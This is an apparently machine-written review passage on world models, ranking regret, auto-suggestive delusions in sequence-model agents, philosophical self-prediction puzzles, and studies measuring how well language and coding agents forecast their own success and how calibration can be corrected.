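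Some world models turn each camera image into a short list of numbers and predict how an action will change those numbers. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to the numbers for a goal image. If training rewards only low prediction error, the model can reach zero error by giving every image the same numbers. Its forecasts are then perfect, but the planner rates all actions as equally good. A model trained this way succeeded on 2% of trials in Push-T, a simulated pushing task, while random actions succeeded on 3%.

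Existing methods prevent this collapse, but Wang and colleagues found a less obvious fault in the models these methods produce. They took a recorded action and its result, then searched for a nearby action the model rated as a better match for the same result. When they carried out both actions in the simulator, the alternative's outcome was farther from the recorded result. A planner with that result as its goal would have ranked the worse action higher.

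The training method searches for an alternative to each recorded action and penalises the model if, averaged over a batch of examples, the alternatives match the recorded results better than the real actions do. The search needs no new data from the environment. Adding the penalty to two existing methods improved planning in all six test settings. The largest gain was from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of a navigation task, and the smallest was from 94.0% to 94.2% on the ordinary version. The repeated runs varied only the planner's random seed, so they don't show whether the small gains would survive retraining.

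The penalty is based on the assumption that the recorded action should match its own result at least as well as a nearby alternative does. This is a useful check on local comparisons, but it gives the model no information about what the alternatives do. When more data can be collected, the method also uses the alternatives to decide which actions to try next, which led to better planning than trying random nearby actions.

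### Ranking regret instead of calibration

Calibration may be the wrong thing to measure if an agent uses forecasts only to compare options. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) makes this argument for a robot controlled by a vision-language model. The controller proposes a movement, and a world model generates a video of the likely result. The controller corrects the movement if the video shows a problem, then compares videos of several similar movements and picks the best. There are no probabilities to calibrate because the controller never outputs a probability of success.

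Zhang and colleagues instead define the controller's error as ranking regret, the difference in value between the best candidate and the one the controller picks, with both values judged by the imagined videos. If the world model misjudges no candidate's value by more than *e*, the total loss from choosing among the candidates is at most 2*e* plus the ranking regret. The 2*e* term is the same bound that applies to any agent choosing by expected value, and the ranking regret accounts for mistakes in comparing the videos.

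Calibration is easier to measure than regret. An agent can measure calibration by comparing its forecasts with the results of the actions it took, but regret also depends on the options it rejected. In a partial check of regret, the controller chose once from imagined videos and once from the real results of all the candidates. In three settings, the two choices matched 82%, 90% and 78% of the time, compared with 52%, 64% and 44% for another world model.

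Zhang and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee low regret. Two choices could agree and both be wrong, and a disagreement between two nearly equal movements counts as much as one between a good movement and a useless one. Suppose one world model changes the choice in 20% of cases, with a loss of 1 each time, and another changes it in 5% of cases, with a loss of 50 each time. The second has higher agreement, but its average loss is 2.5, compared with 0.2 for the first.

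Imagined results helped this robot succeed more often in simulation than the same system without a world model. Its success rate rose from 42% to 72% on combinations of familiar tasks, and from 37.7% to 82% when objects were in new positions. Ranking regret is a good measure when the robot only has to choose among movements, but if it could also stop and ask for help, it would need an accurate estimate of how likely its best movement was to succeed.

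### Does competence require accurate forecasts?

*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an approximate model of its environment, in the sense that an outsider can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. This seems to support the view that good choices require accurate forecasts. If they did, theorists could assume that any agent that acts competently has accurate expectations.

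In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain result 70% of the time. The agent commits to getting that result, over ten attempts, either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. At *k* = 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. At *k* = 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the agent switch goals between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7 can infer that the probability of the result is between about 65% and 74%. Goals with more attempts narrow this range.

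The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, which means that on every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If this holds for all goals with up to *n* stages, where *n* is greater than 1, the reconstructed value of a transition probability *p* is wrong by at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For δ = 10% and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when *p* is 50%. When *p* is 1%, it is at most about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard even if its choices were consistent both with an accident being almost impossible and with it being twice as likely as it really is, a difference that is crucial for some decisions.

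The theorem's strongest requirement is competence at every goal in the class. Raising δ from zero to 30% widens the bound by only a fifth, but the agent must meet that standard even on goals involving actions it would normally never take. The central bank doesn't qualify, because if asked to bet on unemployment at zero inflation, it would bet on 10% and lose. An agent that does well on familiar tasks may do no better than the bank on unfamiliar ones, so good results on familiar tasks don't justify assuming that its forecasts for untried actions are accurate.

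The original theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. Santiago Cifuentes extended the result to partial observability in 2026. The second assumption rules out permanent accidents, such as a fall the robot can't get up from.

The theorem also does not establish where in the agent the knowledge is, or whether the agent can report it. A language agent might choose well but state badly calibrated probabilities, or consult a separate world model that is much worse than the one implied by its choices. This may explain why Llama's function calls on BFCL v4 were mostly right and the revisions mostly wrong.

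Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent competent only at goals one step ahead need not encode the transition probabilities. If one tool works 90% of the time and another 30%, such an agent only has to pick the first. It would make the same choice if the rates were 60% and 50%, so its choice shows which tool is better but not how often either works.

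## A sequence model that treats its own actions as evidence

Richens and colleagues showed that very general competence requires an accurate model of the environment. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can predict its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the results of its own actions.

This can happen when developers turn a sequence model into an agent. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model does with words. A model trained on records of what experts did and what happened next can predict an expert's next action. Developers make it an agent by letting it carry out the action it predicts.

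*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a stock trader with private information. She buys when a stock is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, so she always makes a profit. The records show her trades and profits but not her information. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that she buys half the time, sells half the time and always profits.

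When the model trades, it can only guess, so half its trades lose money. But it still forecasts a profit every time, because every trade in its data made a profit. It is overconfident by 50 percentage points. A larger model or more records of her trades wouldn't help, since the forecast is already correct for the data.

### Observing an action and taking one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions and trace them to the difference between observing and intervening. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is in it. But if the model picks box 1 without knowing where the prize is, its choice is no evidence about the contents.

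Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box that gets opened. For an observed action, Bayes's rule gives

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*a* | θ).

The last factor is how likely the expert is to open *a* when the prize is in θ. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to leave this factor out for the model's own actions, which treats them as interventions. The model's belief about θ and its forecast of finding the prize then both stay at 50% after it picks a box. It can still learn from the result, since finding a frog in box 1 would show that the prize is in box 2.

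Another of their examples shows how the delusion can persist despite repeated failure. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitating model plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best. But an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best, and the model treats its own choice as an expert's. Its probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If it treated the choice as an intervention, the probability would fall to 8%.

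In one simulated run, the model chose a bad machine for 19 of its 20 plays and won only five of the 20. By the end, it would have forecast nearly a 75% chance of winning on that machine. Each loss there was evidence against this belief, whereas the central bank's false belief lasted because it fit all the bank's data. But the model also treated its own choices as evidence that the machine was good, and they outweighed the losses. When the model treated its actions as interventions instead, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

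### Correcting the forecast

The model can't work out the effect of an intervention from the recordings alone, because they don't show what causes what. Ortega and colleagues suggest training the model with an expert present who knows the hidden facts. The model predicts what the expert would do, then acts. The expert reveals the action the model should have taken, and the model learns from this answer. The model's own action stays in the history, but since it didn't depend on the hidden facts, the model learns not to treat it as evidence about them.

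Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model picks box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording can't show what the model would have found. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in box 2 that time.

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need an expert. Developers let the model act, record the real results, and retrain it on these records. Half of the imitation trader's trades lose money, so after retraining it forecasts a 50% chance of profit.

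A model trained on its own actions also needs to be trained on their real results. Suppose a language model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, then continues as if this were established. If developers train it on that text without checking the name, the error gets stronger. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions.

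Correcting the forecast doesn't necessarily improve the choice. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, and the other five varied. The experts always knew the full code, so the model learned to expect success after flipping switches whose settings it could only guess. Retraining on its own attempts cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, since it still didn't know the last five settings. Similarly, with a correct forecast the imitation trader might decide not to trade at all, but it still can't tell whether to buy or sell.

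The problem doesn't arise if nothing hidden from the model influences both the expert's actions and the results of those actions. If the model had the trader's private information, it would learn nothing more about the stock from her choice. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect should be negligible in many applications because the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. The planner for the simulated robot HalfCheetah avoided the problem because it received the robot's full state and learned from the results of its own actions.

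### Expecting one's own future moves to be bad

A sequence model can also be wrong about how it will act later. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart. Picking three diamonds always wins. Picking a heart first wins half the time, whatever the later picks are. Every other sequence loses.

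Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. On average, out of eight games, four start with a diamond and one of those wins. The other four start with a heart, and two of those win. To make the model play to win, developers have it choose as players did in the games they won. Only one in three of those games starts with a diamond, which is the right first move, so the model makes that move with probability 1/3.

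If the model starts with a diamond, it will then pick two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. Its chance of winning is therefore 100%, but it forecasts 25%, which is correct for the random players in its training data.

Retraining on its own play helps here too. In each round, a new model learns from the previous model's games and again plays as in the winning ones. Starting with a diamond now wins twice as often as starting with a heart, so the odds of a diamond double each time:

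| Games the model learns from | Its forecast of winning after a diamond | Its probability of starting with a diamond | Its actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players' | 25% | 1/3 | 67% |
| Its own, after one round of retraining | 100% | 1/2 | 75% |
| Its own, after two rounds | 100% | 2/3 | 83% |
| Its own, after three rounds | 100% | 4/5 | 90% |

One round is enough to correct the forecast. An agent that maximised expected value would then always start with a diamond. This model still often starts with a heart because it copies the mix of first moves in winning games, so its remaining losses come from its decision rule.

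Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states, actions and steps and a single win-or-lose result at the end. It also requires that the initial policy give every action a nonzero probability in every state, and that each new model exactly reproduce the proportions of actions in the winning games.

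With limited data, a model can't meet the last condition. Suppose winning with diamonds required 20 diamonds in a row instead of three. Random players would manage that about once in a million games, and about four in a million winning games would start with a diamond. A sample of 10,000 winning games would probably include no games that start with a diamond, and a model that learned from it might never try one. Even if the model learned the exact proportions, it would need 18 rounds of retraining before it started with a diamond half the time.

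Another test of retraining used tic-tac-toe and a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from games labelled with their results. Developers make it play to win by setting the label to a win. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played against a random opponent and retrained twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a draw counting as half a win, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

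When the model moved first, its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. But practice can improve play for other reasons, so the higher game scores are weak evidence that the model had stopped predicting that it would make bad moves.

### Whether to plan around one's own failings

The card-playing model has no good reason to expect bad moves from itself, but some agents do have such a reason. Philosophers usually discuss these agents using the example of Professor Procrastinate, in the version from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original example to Holly Goldman in 1978.

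A journal invites the professor to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and nothing prevents him from doing so. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let the journal ask someone else.

Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline, because what matters is what he would actually do if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. An expected-value planner would consider how likely he is to write the review if he accepts. If a review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 and an unwritten review is worth 0, he should accept only if that probability is above 60%.

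One objection to actualism is that it seems to demand the impossible. The professor ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write the review, since that would be best. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that his obligation to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline.

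Possibilists also object that actualism excuses an agent from doing his best because of a failing he could avoid. Stephen White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* discusses David Enoch's similar point that "I'm not going to" is no answer when someone tells you to save a drowning child. White agrees that unwillingness to do something now doesn't remove the reasons to do it, but he thinks a prediction about a later choice can affect what you should do now.

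In White's example, you could phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know from experience that you would probably say something cruel. White thinks it may be right to send an email instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that predicting your own conduct treats it as something that isn't up to you. White replies that you can doubt whether a resolution made now will last through the call and still accept full responsibility for what you say.

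White sets a limit on this kind of reasoning. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress people. Suppose keeping the secret is worth 10, telling it now is worth 2, and telling it later is worth 0. If Pierre has only a 5% chance of never telling it, staying silent now has an expected value of 0.5, so an expected-value planner would tell it now.

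White argues that Pierre can't count the popularity in favor of telling, because loyalty to his friend would outweigh it if he could trust himself. Without the popularity, telling now is worth nothing, so he should keep quiet. The email is different because it is meant to spare your mother's feelings, which is also a reason to make a kind phone call.

White's rule fits common judgments about friendship, but following it can lead to a worse expected outcome. White also notes that the rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value. The rule would therefore make no difference to an agent that only maximises one reward.

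### Correct and borrowed forecasts

The professor's forecast that he won't write the review is correct. The card-playing model's low forecast is borrowed from players who behave differently from it. Both forecasts discourage plans that depend on good decisions later, but only the professor's is a good reason to avoid such a plan. Here is the choice of first card for a player whose later moves are random and for one who always follows a diamond with two more:

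| | Later moves are random | Later moves are diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning after a diamond | 25% | 100% |
| Choice with a correct self-forecast | Heart | Diamond |
| Choice with a forecast borrowed from random players | Heart | Heart |
| Choice on the possibilist view | Diamond | Diamond |

A possibilist doesn't need to forecast its later moves, but it makes the wrong first move if they will be random. An expected-value planner makes the right first move whether or not its later moves will be random, provided it forecasts its own moves.

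A borrowed forecast can also be self-confirming. If the professor declined every invitation because few other academics finish their reviews, he would never find out whether he is more reliable than they are. He could accept a few short reviews to test the forecast. If it were correct, more trials wouldn't help, and he would need a way to change his behavior, such as a deadline with a penalty.

White describes a similar case in which Patty is trying to quit smoking. She keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she expects to relapse and wants to save the $10 a new one would cost. But having cigarettes at hand makes a relapse more likely. A planner in her position has to forecast the chance of quitting separately for keeping the pack and for throwing it away, since throwing it away would improve that chance.

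### Evidence from language models

If Douglas and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should reduce both auto-suggestive delusions and predictor-policy incoherence in language models, because it trains the models on the results of their own actions. Recent experiments offer some indirect evidence.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but even models with over 200 billion parameters made more mistakes after seeing errors in their own answers.

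This resembles predictor-policy incoherence, since a sequence model may infer from past errors that whoever is answering makes mistakes. It differs from the trader's delusion because the model's input contains everything needed to compute the sum. The experiment also measured the model's accuracy, not its forecasts.

Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in its history. But they point out that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and may approach each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that don't reason first, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the effect's absence.

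Errors don't always lead to more errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors by language agents, each made up of an earlier error and a later one. The agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type, and 47.5% when they were of different types. Recovering from an error may teach an agent how to handle similar ones, though some types of error may be easier to fix.

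Reinforcement learning can also strengthen bad habits. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a language agent that learned to control a simulated robot by writing code. Some attempts succeeded only after repeated errors, and training rewarded everything the agent had done in them, including the faulty code. The error messages also stayed in the history the agent used to choose its next step. A wave of errors began in round 21 of training and lasted more than ten rounds. The developers added safeguards, including replacing some of the runs used in training, and a small penalty for each error took effect. Test runs with errors then fell from 69 to 14 in 100. Douglas and colleagues' theorem concerns only whether the agent wins in the end, so it doesn't rule out a long period of errors like this one.

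An agent's own weakness can also make a good action unrewarding. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied models that have to ask questions before solving a problem. Reinforcement learning raised their rewards, but their questions didn't become more informative. The quality of the questions had little connection with reward when the model interpreted the answers itself, but a much stronger connection when a better method did. Such a model would therefore be roughly correct to forecast a low reward for asking a good question, just as the professor's low forecast is roughly correct for him. Retraining the model on its own results wouldn't raise that forecast unless the model also got better at using the answers.

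Even a correct forecast may not determine what a language model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, as it moved through a simple grid. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to move in that direction. Reasoning copied from a different decision could also change its next move. The model can therefore act on text in its own reasoning even when that text doesn't fit the situation, but this doesn't show that it treats its own guesses as evidence about the world.

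To test for this delusion, researchers could have a model guess a hidden fact and ask how confident it is, then ask again after showing it the same guess from an expert who knows the answer. A model free of the delusion should be much less confident in its own guess than in the expert's. Some experiments with coding agents ask them to forecast their own success, but compare those forecasts with the agents' actual success rates.

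## Coding agents that forecast their own success

Programming suits comparisons of forecasts with outcomes because automatic tests can decide whether code works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on coding tasks. In the first, the researchers gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a task before giving its forecast.

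Every model was overconfident. Most gave somewhat higher forecasts for the tasks they could solve than for the others. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

### The contract experiment

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The model received nine offers in a row. For each one, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them without further training.

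The offers came from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with some replacements for two models released later. Each of the 512 trials presented nine offers in a different sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, covering all 2⁹ possible sequences, so exactly half of all offers were solvable. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer.

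Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

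The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer offers. Most became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse at it. Accepting fewer offers can raise earnings even when a model's forecasts stay the same. For example, a model might forecast 90% for four fifths of the solvable tasks and two fifths of the unsolvable ones, and 70% for all the rest. If it accepts every offer with a forecast above 50%, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it accepts only those with forecasts above 80%, it earns 20 cents per offer (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4). A model that gave solvable and unsolvable tasks the same forecasts would earn nothing no matter how many it declined.

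According to the prompt, a failed contract meant that the model had been overconfident and should be more judicious, so some of the apparent learning may have been the models following instructions. Even with this hint, no model's average forecast fell to 50%. The models also got no feedback on contracts they declined, so a model that had become too cautious would have had trouble finding out.

### How rational the choices were

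To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far. In each group, they found the cut-off probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

A model should be indifferent to a contract when its forecast chance of success equals its cut-off, so the cut-off shows how the model weighs gains against losses. A model that only maximizes average profit has a cut-off of 50%. If the cut-off is 70%, losing a dollar counts about 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times as much as gaining one. By this measure, all the models were averse to risk. This explains how a small drop in forecasts could cause a large drop in acceptances. For example, a model with a cut-off of 70% accepts a contract when it forecasts a 75% chance of success and declines it when it forecasts 65%.

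The test is fairly weak, however. A model that accepts 95% of its offers will agree with a cut-off of zero 95% of the time, whatever its forecasts are. The models also gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the stated number. A model that declines at 65% may be risk-averse, or it may act on a lower probability than the one it states. Still, the experiment suggests that bad forecasts, rather than a failure to use them, caused most of the losses.

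### Before, during and after the work

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software. The models could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast of their success after each one. The forecasts mostly didn't improve as the models got to know the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

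All ten models were overconfident, and the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and more slowly on tasks they later failed, so their forecasts distinguished these two groups of tasks better at first, but then less well than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

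Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. The forecasts came from a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. This forecaster could read files but couldn't run code or tests. Its average forecasts were:

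| When it made the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

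The forecasts fell as the work went on, and Claude's ended up below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use for identifying failures, because forecasts fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. A user who stopped every attempt with a low forecast would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

Forecasts that an agent makes while working may be more useful for coding than for some other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three models, and for all of them these forecasts predicted the final result better on terminal tasks, where an agent types commands into a computer, than on long web-research tasks. The paper's explanation is that commands change files, so early mistakes limit what the agent can do later.

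Prompting the forecaster to look for bugs lowered its forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points. One patch was supposed to make a library website show a new identifier. With the ordinary prompt, the forecaster judged the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. With the bug-hunting prompt, it found that other code would still omit the identifier and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones.

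The bug-hunting reviewers may not have been able to recognise bad patches in general. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones, so it had become more pessimistic about both. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which looks more like detection of bad patches. But only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's were correct, and the difference between correct and incorrect patches was not statistically significant for either model.

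The small sample also casts doubt on the paper's most surprising result, that forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures better than those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues measured this by the chance that a random success gets a higher forecast than a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT scored 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.50–0.75 and 0.46–0.70). The order was the same for all three models, which is only suggestive. The overconfidence is far too large for the small sample to explain.

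The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favoring their own patches. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets. Asking several models for a forecast before the work began wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

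### Correcting the level and improving the ranking

The forecasts are too high on average, and they barely distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues corrected the overestimation in GPT's forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated forecasts to observed results. This reduced the average gap between forecasts and success rates to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 points for the bug-hunting reviewer.

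But GPT could have had a gap of zero by forecasting 35% for every patch. That constant forecast would also have had a Brier score of 0.23, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.40 for GPT's ordinary reviews and the 0.31 for its bug-hunting reviews. The same is true for the other two models. Someone who knew only an agent's past success rate could have made more accurate forecasts than the agent did.

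Which repair matters depends on the decision. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 35 are correct. Adding a correct patch to a product gains 1, and adding an incorrect one loses 1. One team adds every patch with a forecast above 50%. Another has time to test only 40 patches, so it picks those with the highest forecasts, choosing at random among ties:

| Forecasts | First team's gain | Correct patches the second team finds |
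|---|---|---|
| 73% for every patch | −30 | 14 |
| 35% for every patch | 0 | 14 |
| 94% for 40 patches (28 correct), 59% for the other 60 (7 correct) | −30 | 28 |
| 70% for the same 40 patches, 12% for the other 60 | +16 | 28 |

Correcting only the level of the agent's forecasts stops the first team from adding patches it shouldn't, but doesn't help the second team. Improving only how the forecasts rank patches doubles the number of correct patches the second team finds, but the first team still adds every patch. The first team needs both changes to make a profit.

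A uniform correction is enough if the ranking is already good. Subtracting 38 points from the forecasts in the third row gives 56% and 21%, which still aren't accurate but lead the first team to the right choice. The Sonnet models made a similar gain in the contract experiment when they became more cautious. The ranking in the third row, though, scores 0.81 on the measure Kaddour and colleagues used, much better than the 0.49 to 0.64 they found for single forecasts.

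A better ranking requires more information about each attempt. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared the two repairs on question-answering agents. On a set of hard science questions, temperature scaling, which makes all forecasts more or less extreme by a single factor, cut the average gap from 42 points to 14 but left the ranking score at 0.61. A small statistical model trained on 48 features of the whole run, such as how the probabilities of the agent's words changed from step to step, cut the gap to 10 points and raised the ranking score to 0.71.

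A correction fitted to one set of tasks may also be wrong for another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, which were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability of being right was just under 10%. Subtracting 25 points from every forecast would nearly correct the average confidence on these guesses but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

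### Terminal tasks

In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, published a comparison of GLM-5.2, a leading model with freely available weights, and two much smaller models. The models read the descriptions of terminal tasks and forecast their success before taking any action:

| | Success rate, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
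|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but its forecasts still did no better than giving every task the same probability of success. On the easier tasks its Brier score was 0.21, and a forecast of 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20.

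Suvarna and colleagues also had each model choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task. On the easier tasks, a random choice was correct 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have been correct 85% of the time. Qwen's choices were correct 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen forecast an 18% chance of success before starting. It then judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, but only one was.

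### Training agents to predict failure

Developers can also train an agent to forecast its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, mostly on simulated household tasks described in text. The agent stated a probability of eventual success at every step. When the attempt ended, it received a reward for each forecast of

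1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the forecast and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* = *p*. With a 20% chance of success, forecasting 20% earns 0.84 on average and forecasting 90% earns 0.35. The agent therefore has no incentive to exaggerate.

Training reduced the average gap between forecasts and results from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this reduction came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts.

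The ranking improved too, but less. The score for forecasts in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, so its forecasts improved without hurting its performance.

Almost all of this improvement came from recognising which tasks were too hard. Hathidara detected no improvement in the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The better forecasts would therefore help a user decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which of several attempts to keep. In a second set of text games, the agent did get better at judging an attempt during its first few steps. Each version of the reward had only one training run, so the differences between versions may be due to chance.

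Recognising good attempts still matters for the most capable coding agents. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five tries at each of its tasks in unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but on all five tries for only 9, which leaves 38 tasks where only some of its tries earned full marks. GPT-6 Astra had 21 such tasks. Knowing that an agent can solve one of these tasks would not be enough to identify which of its tries succeeded.

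*ANTE* (October 2026) trains coding agents to predict the result of each step. It rewards a forecast that the agent chose to trust if the forecast comes true, even if the agent predicted that a check would fail. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to judge which questions they could answer. Such training can change how well a model answers questions, so they compared its judgments with its abilities after training. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of accurate judgments and preserved ability. A small model trained this way can pass the questions it can't answer to a larger one.

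### The newest frontier models

The few tests of newer frontier models have had mixed results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering rather than coding, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. When the evidence was easy to find, Claude Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Its confidence was less reliable between 80% and 89%, where 13 of 20 answers were right.

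Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable in a capable model, but one good result doesn't show that a model is calibrated in general. An agent may also be too optimistic about whether it will succeed but too pessimistic about how long it will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to forecast how long a task would take them, and the forecasts were mostly too high, whereas people tend to underestimate.

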